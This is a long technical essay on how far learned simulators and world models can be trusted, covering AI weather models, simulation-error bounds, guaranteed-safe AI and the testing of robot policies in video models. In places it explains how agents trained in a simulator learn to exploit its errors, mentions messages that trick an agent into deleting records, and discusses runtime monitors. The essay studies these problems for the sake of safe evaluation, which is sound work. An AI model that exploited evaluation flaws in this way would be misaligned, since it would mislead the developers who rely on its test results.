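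Most of the AI models had smaller errors overall than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

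That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the AI models and HRES were producing different kinds of forecast. GraphCast, one of the AI models, had learned to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi had learned to minimise absolute error, which leads to the median, the middle outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 37°C. The average is

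0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 37 = 38°C.

The median is 37°C. On days that reach 42°C, these forecasts are 4°C and 5°C too low, even if the forecaster knows the exact probabilities. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which sometimes includes the extreme. Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell therefore favours HRES. Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem and also examined cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

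The results also depend on the reference data. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against its own starting data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of the temperature records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when its own starting data were the reference. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

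Two other studies suggest that the AI models had more information about extremes than their raw forecasts showed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based and AI models contain similar amounts of information, and that most differences in ranking come from poor calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical adjustment to every model's forecasts before comparing them. After this adjustment, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

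Newer AI systems produce many possible forecasts, so they don't have to settle on an average or a median. Physics World (2026) reported that Zhang's team suspected these systems would have similar limits, but the two October 2026 studies described earlier found the opposite for heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2.

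Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell, because the model gave lower probabilities to records that didn't happen. For the most extreme heat, more than two local standard deviations beyond the old record, its overall score was 61% better than the physics-based system's. But in the 28 cases in which such heat occurred, its forecasts were about 18% worse. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but they don't show that a model can predict unprecedented heat when it comes. The evidence is stronger for cold, where WeatherNext 2's average error score in the 203 most extreme cases was about half the physics-based system's.

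The newer models also do well on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 storms. The two operational models outperformed the physics-based forecasts by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide.

These successes don't contradict Sun and colleagues' result. The newer models had decades of strong storms to learn from, and a record-breaking event in one place may resemble an event from somewhere else in the world that is in the training data. The version of FourCastNet that failed had been trained on no comparable storm from anywhere. But the studies also differ in the models they tested and the events they chose. Somebody would have to repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment with one of the newer models to find out whether producing many forecasts helps with weather unlike any in the training data.

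### What a track record supports

A track record supports trust in a learned model for cases like the ones in the record, even if nobody knows how the model works. If a model fails in a proportion p of n independent checks, the 95% range for its true failure rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 failures in 1,000 checks, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3.6% to 6.4%. The calculation uses no theory of the weather, but it assumes that future cases will come from the same mix as the checked ones, and the formula cannot detect when they don't.

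AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of how proteins fold, shows how much a model can achieve by learning from data without a theory. Buijsman and Durán cite the explanation that it works because the library of known structures for single protein domains is essentially complete, so new cases rarely fall outside it. But AlphaFold can also predict the shape of haemoglobin without haem, the iron-containing part the protein needs, although that shape would never exist on its own in nature. Its record is a good reason to trust its predictions for the proteins it covers, but weaker evidence that it has captured the physics of folding.

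Running a learned model for longer adds no new observations of the real world. Once trained, AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading physics-based ones, so researchers hope to use similar models to simulate thousands of years of climate and count rare extremes. Sun and colleagues warn that such runs may provide no reliable information about storms stronger than those in the few decades of training data.

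A warmer climate makes the difficulty worse because the mix of weather changes. Sun and colleagues cite encouraging work by Rackow and others in which AI models remained fairly good at short-term forecasts under climate change. But a forecast starts from the observed state of the warmer atmosphere and runs for only a few days, whereas a climate projection has to produce that state itself and remain accurate for decades.

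### What it would take to rely on extrapolation

The most direct test is to remove one kind of event from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still predict that event. Builders of other learned simulators can do the same. A developer who simulates her company's servers could remove every recording of a full disk, retrain the simulator and compare its output with a real server whose disk is full. She would also need to train a control copy with the same number of recordings removed at random, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the simulator had less data.

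Even if the simulator passes, she can trust it on a fault that nobody has recorded, such as a failing memory chip, only if she can explain why that fault is like a full disk in the respects that matter. The cyclones show how easily such an argument can go wrong, since two storms with the same central pressure turned out to be different kinds of event. Meteorologists could explain the difference because they know what drives each kind. So extrapolation still takes theory, even if the theory is in the argument about the model rather than in the model itself.

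Theory can also supply the missing examples. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to generate storms stronger than any on record and adding these to the training data. The learned model would then not have to extrapolate as far, but its forecasts of such storms would depend on the physics-based model being right. Sun and colleagues are less in favor of using generative AI to create the storms, because nobody has yet shown that it can produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data. For a server, the developer can more simply cause many faults on a spare machine and record what happens.

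She also needs a way to notice when a test goes beyond what the simulator can handle, because the output may still look normal. Checking each value against its range in the recordings isn't enough, because disk usage and memory usage may each be at ordinary levels in a combination that never occurred. If she can find nothing similar in the recordings, and has no good argument that the new situation works like a familiar one, the simulator's track record elsewhere gives her no reason to believe its output there.

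## What must a simulated world get right for an AI agent's behaviour to carry over?

A simulated server can leave out almost everything about a real one. An agent that reads and types text in a terminal can't see the building, the cables or the engineer on duty, so it may behave the same way without them. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) works out exactly what a simulator has to preserve. The title alludes to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds plausible sensations to a brain in a vat, and the brain may be unable to tell that it has no body.

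### When two worlds are the same to every agent

Rosas and colleagues define an agent's interface as the set of probabilities that connect its actions with what it observes. For every sequence of actions a, of any length, the interface gives the probability of each sequence of observations o:

p(o_0, o_1, …, o_{t+1} | a_0, a_1, …, a_t).

How the world produces these observations is not part of the interface.

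Suppose a real server and a simulated one share an interface, meaning that after the same history, both give each response with the same probability. The agent's policy is also the same with either server, so every run has the same probability with both. This holds for any agent, however capable. An agent that can tell the simulated server from the real one must be using some difference in their interfaces.

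Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot with a deck of cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and its camera shows only whether the top card is red or black. Suppose the deck has 13 cards, six red and seven black. A full simulation would have to distinguish 13! orders, about 6.2 billion. A simulation that tracks only the order of the colours needs

13! / (6! × 7!) = 1,716

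states, and the robot's observations have exactly the same probabilities. During the first pass through the deck after a shuffle, it is even enough to count colours. After two red and three black cards, four of the remaining eight are red, so the next card is red with a probability of 50%.

A cleverer robot would still behave the same in the small simulation as in the full one. But if an engineer fits a camera that can read the numbers on the cards, the interface changes and the small simulation is no longer good enough. Similarly, a simulated server that ignores how long commands take is good enough only for agents that can't measure time.

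As a general rule, a builder can ignore a difference between two states of the world if no sequence of actions would ever reveal it to the agent. The builder can't ignore whether a file has been deleted, for instance, because a later command to open it would fail. However, Rosas and colleagues show that the smallest possible simulator sometimes requires negative "probabilities", in which case nobody can interpret its hidden states or generate a sequence of them.

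The interface also covers only what reaches the agent. If an agent emails a customer's password to a stranger and never hears about it again, its observations are the same whether or not the stranger robs the customer. Matching the interface is enough to learn what the agent does, but a tester who wants to know what harm results has to model the consequences separately.

All of this requires an exact match, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work. A learned simulator will rarely match exactly, and nobody could confirm an exact match by testing every sequence of actions, because with ten possible actions at each step there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions.

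### How small errors add up

We can measure how closely two distributions match by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a real server reports a backup in 20.0% of cases and a simulated one in 20.1%, the distance between their reports is 0.001.

Suppose this distance is at most e at every step, in every situation the agent reaches. Imagine running the agent in both worlds side by side. As long as the two runs have been identical so far, we can draw the next observations in such a way that they agree with a probability of at least 1 − e. After T steps, the runs are still identical with a probability of at least (1 − e)^T. An event can happen in one run and not in the other only if the runs have separated. For any event E, therefore,

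|P_sim(E) − P_real(E)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ T × e.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, call results of this kind simulation lemmas. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that older versions overestimate the effect of errors in long runs, because they keep adding errors after the two worlds have nothing left in common. With e = 0.001 and T = 200, the simple bound T × e is 0.2 and the paper's tighter bound is about 0.18.

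A bound of 0.2 is enough to tell a poor agent from a good one. If one agent completes 30% of simulated tasks and another completes 90%, the first agent's real success rate is at most 50% and the second's is at least 70%. But the bound is useless for estimating the rate of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Even if the simulated rate were zero, the real rate could be as high as about 20%, which is 2,000 times higher than 1 in 10,000. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need an e of 0.0000005.

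This is a worst case, but it can happen. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is the best possible with an example that also applies to servers. Suppose a real server never crashes, while the simulated one crashes with a probability of 0.001 at each step and never recovers. Every error is in the same direction and lasts for the rest of the run, so after 200 steps the simulated server has crashed in 18% of runs and the real one in none.

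Most errors do less damage. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states the lemma in a form that shows why. Applied to the probability of an event, it gives the exact difference between the simulated and real probabilities as a sum over the steps of a real run, averaged over runs. Each step contributes

Σ_o [p_θ(o) − p(o)] × V(o),

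where p_θ(o) and p(o) are the simulated and real probabilities of the next observation o, and V(o) is the probability that the event will happen in the simulator after o. An error matters only if it changes how likely the event is.

In the earlier example of the agent that deletes a customer's records, the simulated server reports a backup in 90% of cases instead of 20%, a total variation distance of 0.7. With deletion rates of 80% after such a report and 10% otherwise, the error in the overall rate is

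(0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.49,

which is the gap between the simulated 73% and the real 24%. An equally large error in the colour of the command prompt would contribute nothing if the agent ignored colour.

Total variation is a poor measure for video. It counts two frames that differ by one barely visible pixel as completely different, so a model that predicts one when the other occurs has the maximum distance of 1. Jiang points out that many builders minimise the average difference between predicted and actual images, which doesn't make total variation small. A small visual error still matters if its consequences are large.

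*On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for that case. Suppose a simulator misplaces a robot's gripper by up to 1 mm at each step, and that an existing gap between the simulated and real positions grows by at most a factor of L per step, counting the robot's own reaction to it. After t steps the gap is at most

1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1) millimetres.

After 40 steps the bound is about 10 mm if L is 0.9, but about 443 mm if L is 1.1. A robot that corrects its own mistakes keeps L low, while a cup balanced on the edge of a table makes it high. Since L is hard to know in advance, measured comparisons with real robots are more informative than the bound.

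### The error has to be small where the agent goes

The bound T × e also holds if e is an average, provided the average is over the situations that the tested agent reaches. Builders usually measure a simulator's error on recordings of people or earlier agents instead.

Suppose a simulated server has an error of 0.5 when the disk is full and no error otherwise. If the disk is full in 1 of every 1,000 recorded steps, the average error on the recordings is 0.0005, and the bound over 200 steps is 0.1. A developer then tests an agent that writes huge log files and spends one step in ten with a full disk. The average error for this agent is 0.05 and the bound is 10, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

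Recordings are still useful if they overlap enough with what the new agent does. If no situation comes up more than C times as often for the agent as in the recordings, the model's average error for the agent is at most C times its average error on the recordings. In the example, C is 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma with a separate term for the difference between the tested policy and the one that collected the data. In that version, the error can grow with the square of the run's length, which is why some researchers let agents practise in a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

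Jiang averages the error over the situations the agent reaches in reality, which a developer can't observe before she deploys it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages over the situations the agent reaches inside the model. The developer can therefore take situations from the agent's simulated runs, recreate them on a spare server and compare the server's next outputs with the model's. She would have to repeat this for each new agent, because another agent may reach different situations.

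### Agents that learn to exploit errors

Training inside a simulator can lead an agent into situations that the simulator gets wrong, while an agent trained elsewhere has no particular reason to end up in them. If a simulated server reports success after a command that would fail on a real one, and success earns a reward, training makes the agent use that command more often.

Even small random errors have this effect once an agent selects among many options. Suppose it chooses between 100 plans that would each succeed in 50% of real cases, and the simulator's estimates of their success rates have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan with the highest estimate will typically appear to succeed in about 75% of cases, because the agent picks the plan whose success rate is most overestimated. With 10,000 plans, the highest estimate would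 be about 89%, but the chosen plan would still succeed in only 50% of real cases.

Jeen (2024) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that learned simulators can be "pathologically incorrect" outside their training distribution. His experiments show a closely related problem in learned estimates of how much reward an action will bring, rather than in a world model. In one, he removed every leftward move from the data and trained agents to reach two goals. The standard method overrated the missing moves and its agent reached neither goal, while a method that lowered the estimates for actions absent from the data reached both. In another experiment, the predicted rewards rose as the data became scarcer and worse, although the agents performed poorly.

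Training does limited damage if the simulator is accurate everywhere. Lobel and Parr note that the best policy in an approximate model is worse than the best real policy by at most twice the bound for a single policy. With the figures above, the success rate would fall by up to 40 percentage points. But a low average error on recordings doesn't show that the simulator is accurate everywhere, since training can lead the agent into situations the recordings lack.

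A developer should therefore distrust an agent's high score in the simulator it trained in. Choosing the best of 100 agents by their simulated scores creates a milder form of the same problem, even if none of them trained there. In both cases, she can get a fairer estimate by testing the agent on real servers, or at least in a simulator with different errors.

### Being right only about the question

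Some errors don't matter because they have no effect on the quantity the tester wants to know. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. They start with a set of policies and a set of functions v, each of which assigns a number to every situation. The number could be the probability that the agent will go on to delete the records. Two models are value equivalent for these policies and functions if, one step ahead, they always give the same expected reward plus future value. Leaving rewards aside, a simulator is value equivalent to the real world if

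Σ_o p_θ(o) × v(o) = Σ_o p(o) × v(o)

in every situation, whichever of the policies chooses the action.

Suppose real servers report a backup from today in 30% of cases, a backup from yesterday in 30%, and no backup in 40%. The simulator never reports yesterday's backups and reports today's in 60% of cases. If the agent deletes the records in 80% of cases after either kind of backup and in 10% without one, the deletion rate is

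0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%

in both worlds, even though the total variation distance is 0.3. The simulator gives the right answer for this agent and this question. It gives a wrong one for an agent that trusts only today's backups, or if the developer asks how often the agent warns a customer that a backup is out of date.

This is a mathematical counterpart of Parker's view that a model should be adequate for a purpose. Grimm and colleagues also show that each added policy or function can only reduce the number of models that qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment remains. A tester who knows which agents and which harms she cares about can therefore accept a much less accurate simulator than a tester who wants to test every future agent for harms nobody has thought of yet.

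Training a simulator only on the quantity of interest can favour a wrong simulator, as a counterexample from Jiang shows. In a customer service version of it, half the customers want a refund and half want a replacement, and each is satisfied only with the right offer. In the recordings, agents made offers at random. A correct simulator generates each kind of customer half the time, so its customer matches the recorded one half the time. If satisfaction is 1 and dissatisfaction is 0, its average squared error is 0.5. A wrong simulator, with a single kind of customer whose satisfaction is always 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25.

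Training on this error would therefore favour the wrong simulator. That simulator would also pass a test against the old agents, who satisfied half their customers. But an agent that finds out what each customer wants would satisfy every real customer and score only 50% in the simulator. More recordings wouldn't correct this, because the fault is in how error is measured. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly concludes that a world model's safety can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone.

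### Proving safety inside a model

Even in a perfect simulator, a finite number of runs can miss a rare harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that an AI system is safe instead of relying on samples of its behaviour. Developers would supply a world model and a formal safety specification, such as "the agent never deletes records without a backup". A program called a verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification in every run the model allows, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

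One scale grades world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded. Level 0 means having no world model, and a trained black-box simulator is only at Level 1. Models fully audited by human experts are at Level 3, and models formally verified against the laws of physics are at Level 4. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a simplified symbolic model for the verifier as it learns.

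A proof about a model does not prove the same thing about the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to guarantee that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail, but they had no such guarantee for the landing itself. An analysis he cites attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. For AI systems in the physical world, he expects at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

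Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most e at each step, a policy that is certainly safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − e)^n over n steps. With e = 0.001 and 200 steps, this lower bound is about 82%. The proof removes the uncertainty that comes from running too few tests, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the simulator's errors.

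They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but much less so for a black-box simulator, whose assumptions are hidden in its parameters. They further argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because carrying out one plan successfully takes much less knowledge than ruling out every harmful one.

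*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives a better answer. Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, argues that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model allows everything that can happen, and the agent is safe in every case the model allows, then the agent is safe in reality too, and no errors accumulate. But such a model also allows many things that never happen, so requiring safety in every case rules out some safe and useful actions. Ammann acknowledges that her proposal for screening viruses in this way would also exclude some helpful gene therapies.

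She would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming observations and switches to a more cautious system if they don't match. One critic replied under her post that it is "risible" to think such models could be both correct and informative, and that a monitor would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second point seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model is still accurate. But the monitor would be too late if it detected the problem only after an agent had deleted the only copy of a customer's records.

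The first point is stronger, especially for language. Ammann herself doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots. A model that is never wrong about what customers might type would have to allow almost any message, including ones that trick the agent into deleting records, so no proof about the agent would succeed. A developer could instead put a small program between the agent and the database that blocks every deletion unless the program itself has checked the backup. The developer could then try to prove that this program works whatever the agent requests. The proof would need an accurate model of the database and the backup system, but not of the customers.

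## Do robots perform in learned video worlds as they do in reality?

Mathematical bounds on a simulator's error describe the worst case, and for video they are usually too loose to be useful. Robotics researchers can instead run the same policies in a video model and on a physical robot, then compare the results. If the results agree well, testing in the video model would save a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 runs on real robots took 100 hours of human labour.

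### From a camera image to a success rate

Most studies follow roughly the same procedure as the Gemini Robotics Team's test with Veo. The policy gets a real camera image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and then takes turns with the video model until time runs out. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), the first version of WorldGym, uses a second model instead of a person to judge the result. This model, which handles images and text, looks at some of the frames and judges whether the robot has completed the task.

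The simulated success rate is the share of simulated runs that the judge marks as successful. Researchers compare it with the success rate on hardware, usually for several policies at once. Most report the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if the policies' points lie on a rising straight line. Some also report a measure of rank violation, which penalises a wrongly ordered pair of policies more heavily if their real success rates are far apart, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026).

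Some studies replay a fixed list of actions instead of letting the policy respond to the generated frames. This is an easier test, because the policy can't react to mistakes in the video. In an example from *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the gripper misses an object but the video shows the object rising with it, so the policy may start carrying an object that the real robot would have left on the table. Replay also requires a list of the policy's actions, so it can't forecast what the policy would do in new situations.

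### Comparisons with real robots

In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the video model learned partly from 30 hours of a robot playing with objects, mostly without supervision. The team then trained 18 policies of very different quality by varying the number and quality of demonstrations. The tasks included putting a carrot in a bowl, stacking blocks and folding a towel. The team ran each policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in the video model, and the success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.88. For several policies, the team also compared the proportions of different failures, such as missed grasps and slips, and found them broadly similar.

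Other studies report higher correlations. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) let policies react to the generated video and found a correlation of 0.989 with real evaluations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies with 90 real sessions each, but it used replayed actions.

The picture changes when researchers look at the rates themselves. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five world models, including their own, in *Inertial Video World Models*. Four policies opened and closed drawers in each model, with 18 runs per policy and task. The team compared the results with published success rates from real robots:

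| World model | Average gap to the real success rate |
|---|---|
| InertialWorld (the team's own) | 15.1 points |
| WorldGym | 20.6 points |
| Vid2World | 29.0 points |
| RLVR-World | 31.7 points |
| DriftWorld | 42.1 points |

If real success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a constant guess of 50% would be off by 25 points on average. Three of the five models had larger average errors than that.

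InertialWorld ranked the four policies correctly, with success rates of 13.9%, 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4%. But each rate comes from 36 runs, so the middle two policies differed by a single success, 20 against 21, and their order could easily be luck. The weakest policy was clearly worse than the others.

### How precise is the check itself?

Some of the disagreement in these studies comes from too few runs. For a policy that succeeds half the time, a success rate measured over 20 real runs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points, so the measured rate can easily fall between about 30% and 70%. Over 50 simulated runs, the standard error is 7 points. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard error of about 13 points, even if the simulator is perfect.

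The same noise lowers the correlation. If the true success rates of PlayWorld's policies average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, a perfect simulator would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.91 with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. The reported 0.88 may therefore be close to what a perfect simulator would achieve on this test.

Small studies can also produce a high correlation partly by luck. For six policies, a correlation of 0.983 has a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 0.85, under the usual assumptions. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies with only five real runs per policy and task, so the standard error of each real result could be as high as 22 percentage points.

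For a policy that succeeds half the time, reducing the standard error to 2 percentage points would take 625 real runs. At 2.4 minutes per run, that is 25 hours for one policy and 450 hours for 18. Researchers want simulators partly to avoid this work, but they can't confirm that a simulator's success rates are accurate without doing much of it.

### Why a high correlation can hide wrong rates

A simulated test can go wrong in either direction. Let a be the probability that a run which would fail in reality counts as a success in the simulation, and b the probability that a real success counts as a failure. A policy with a real success rate of p then has a simulated success rate of

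a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + (1 − a − b)p.

If a and b are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, the simulated success rate rises linearly with the real one. The correlation between the two is then exactly 1, even when the simulated rates are far from the real ones. With a = b = 0.2, for example, a policy that succeeds in 10% of real runs has a simulated rate of 26%, and one that succeeds in 90% has a simulated rate of 74%. The policies are ranked correctly, but both rates are off by 16 percentage points.

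A high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either, especially if one policy is much worse than the others. Consider four imaginary policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 5% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Simulated success rate | 15% | 75% | 70% | 65% |

The correlation is 0.96, even though the simulator ranks the three good policies in reverse order. Nearly all of the correlation comes from policy A, which does badly both in the simulator and in reality. A developer rarely needs a simulator to spot a bad policy, and usually wants to know which of several decent ones is best.

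### Using a conventional simulator as the standard

Because real runs are scarce, some researchers compare the video model with a conventional, physics-based simulator instead. LIBERO, a common choice, can start hundreds of runs from the same positions and record whether each one succeeded. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starting positions in LIBERO and in its video model. Those 2,400 runs would take about 96 hours on real robots at the speed given earlier.

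Their model ranked all eight policies correctly. Its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 points on average and by at most 7 points. A second video model's success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO's, but it was much less useful for choosing a policy. The three best policies succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of runs in LIBERO but in about 67%, 69% and 67% in the second video model, where the best policy did not score highest.

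These results show that a video model can reproduce success rates accurately when the world it imitates is regular enough and there is enough data from it. They can't show that the rates hold for a real robot, because LIBERO may simulate friction, lighting or slipping objects inaccurately. If a policy's success rate were 20 points higher in LIBERO than on a real robot, a video model within 3 points of LIBERO would give a rate 17 to 23 points too high.

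Liu and colleagues also used LIBERO to check their model's success rates, but ran a separate experiment on a real robot. They trained policies inside a version of their video model and tested them on four real tasks, with 50 trials per task. Success rose by an average of 20 points over the starting policy. The model was therefore accurate enough to learn from, but the experiment didn't test whether its predicted success rates were right.

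### Video models that are too optimistic or too pessimistic

Weak policies often do better in a video model than they should. Liu and colleagues found that two world models gave higher success rates than LIBERO, especially for weak policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. They attribute this to training on demonstrations, which mostly show people completing the task. A model trained on few missed grasps may generate a successful grasp where the robot would have missed. Yin and colleagues compared generated videos with recordings of a real robot and found the same fault, which they call "hallucinated success". It was the most common failure in models trained on human data. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* also tended to make the tasks easier than they were on the real robot.

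*DreamTrue* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how often this happens, again with a conventional simulator as the standard. For its baseline model, the line that best fits the results is

simulated rate = 0.087 + 0.919 × true rate.

In the earlier formula, a is about 0.09 and b is close to zero, meaning that on average the model turned about 9% of failures into successes and hardly any successes into failures. People judged these videos, so the errors came from the videos themselves. An improved model reduced the average gap from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Its overall bias was only 0.4 points because it overrated some policies and underrated others, so a tester who checked only the overall bias would have missed most of the remaining error.

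The judge can add optimism of its own. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, checked their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 recordings of real robots. It recognised all 24 successes but also passed 6 of the 24 failures. If it did the same with generated videos, a policy with a true success rate of 20% would score

20% + 0.25 × 80% = 40%,

while a policy with a true rate of 80% would score 85%, even if every video were accurate. Other judges may behave differently. Quevedo and colleagues found that theirs, GPT-4o, rarely passed a failure.

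By contrast, video models underrate strong policies. The second video model in the PrimeSim study underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, and the Gemini Robotics Team's model predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. This is probably because a successful run needs many correct frames in a row. If a cup blurs or vanishes halfway through, even a skilful policy may fail to pick it up.

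Quevedo and colleagues found that, compared with LIBERO, their model underrated actions like those in its training data and overrated unfamiliar ones. It still ranked the policies in the right order. But if a developer trained a video model on recordings of her current policy, this bias would favour any new policy that behaved differently.

### A faster setting that reversed a ranking

Many video models generate a frame by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. Using fewer steps is faster, which matters when a test needs thousands of runs. Scardecchia and Yang ran three robot policies on 17 tasks in five world models, once with ten steps per frame and once with two. They compared the results with published success rates from real robots.

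All five models work with compressed codes instead of full images. Three use compression trained only to reproduce images well. The other two use compression also trained to capture how a scene changes over time, by predicting either the next code or the action that led to it.

| How the compression was trained | Correlation with ten steps | Correlation with two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Images only, standard version | 0.51 | 0.21 |
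| Images only, no extra training on robot videos | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Images only, with an earlier frame as a guide | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Images and actions | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Images and next code | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With two steps, the three image-only models ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, even though OpenVLA does better on real robots. The other two models ranked them correctly. Training one of the image-only models for twice as long didn't help, as its correlation still fell from 0.61 to 0.20. The experiment used only one training run of each model, so repeating it could change the exact figures.

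Scardecchia and Yang could have missed the problem if they had checked only one policy at a time, because the damage appeared only when they compared policies with each other. For a single policy, the image-only models predicted which tasks would be hard for it about as well with two steps as with ten, and the correlation never changed by more than 0.14.

The earlier formula shows how this can happen when error rates differ between policies. Suppose policy X succeeds in 50% of real runs and policy Y in 60%. If the simulator turns 30% of X's failures into successes but only 10% of Y's, and makes no other errors, X scores 65% in simulation and Y scores 64%. A developer who speeds up a simulator should therefore check again that it ranks known policies correctly, even if the slower version passed.

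### Better pictures, worse tests

Looking at the videos doesn't reliably show whether robots' success rates in them match the real ones. Giving the compression an earlier frame as a guide made Scardecchia and Yang's videos more accurate in every condition they tested, but didn't improve the agreement with real success rates. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, RLVR-World reproduced recorded robot videos better than WorldGym on three of four measures, but its success rates were 11 points further from the real ones. RLVR-World also had an advantage on the videos, because 1,015 of the 1,024 test recordings were in its training data.

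Ma and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale, using videos from more than 100 teams in a public competition. People scored each complete run from 0 to 3, according to whether it ended as the real run had and how realistic it looked. Models whose backgrounds stayed most stable tended to get lower scores. One reason is that a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but shows nothing the robot does. Measures of how well objects kept their appearance and perspective matched the human scores much better, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.88. Some of that agreement is built in, because the human scores also depend on realism.

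The team also trained a model to replace the human scorers. It gave exactly the same score as they did in 87.8% of videos and was within one level in 99.2%. But a one-level error can still be an error about whether the simulation predicted the result, because a score of 2 means that the video had the right outcome but looked poor, and a score of 1 means that it looked good but had the wrong outcome.

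### What a developer can rely on

These results best support using simulated tests for coarse ranking. A developer with 20 candidate policies could use a video model to discard the clearly bad ones before using a real robot. She would first need to check that the model ranks similar policies correctly. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the model.

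There is much less evidence that simulators can correctly rank policies with similar success rates. A developer would need about 385 real runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. Those runs would take roughly 31 hours. Studies with 20 real runs per policy can't show whether a simulator gets such close comparisons right.

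The evidence doesn't support treating a simulated success rate as the real one. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the smallest average gap between simulated and real success rates was 15 points. The PrimeSim study found a much smaller gap, but its comparison was with another simulator rather than real robots. A developer might be able to correct the simulated rates with some real trials, but the correction could fail for a new policy if a and b change.

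Rare failures are the hardest to test for. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* included 540 real runs in total. If a robot drops something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, that many runs would contain only about 0.5 such accidents on average. The optimistic bias is also most worrying here, because a model trained on few accidents may generate a normal run instead. The judge could also miss an accident. Scardecchia and Yang's judge received only three frames of each run, so a robot could knock over a glass between them and still pass. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of good runs, those false alarms would outnumber the real accidents by about ten to one. When a video shows a dangerous failure, the developer can recreate the scene with a harmless object and check whether the real robot does the same.

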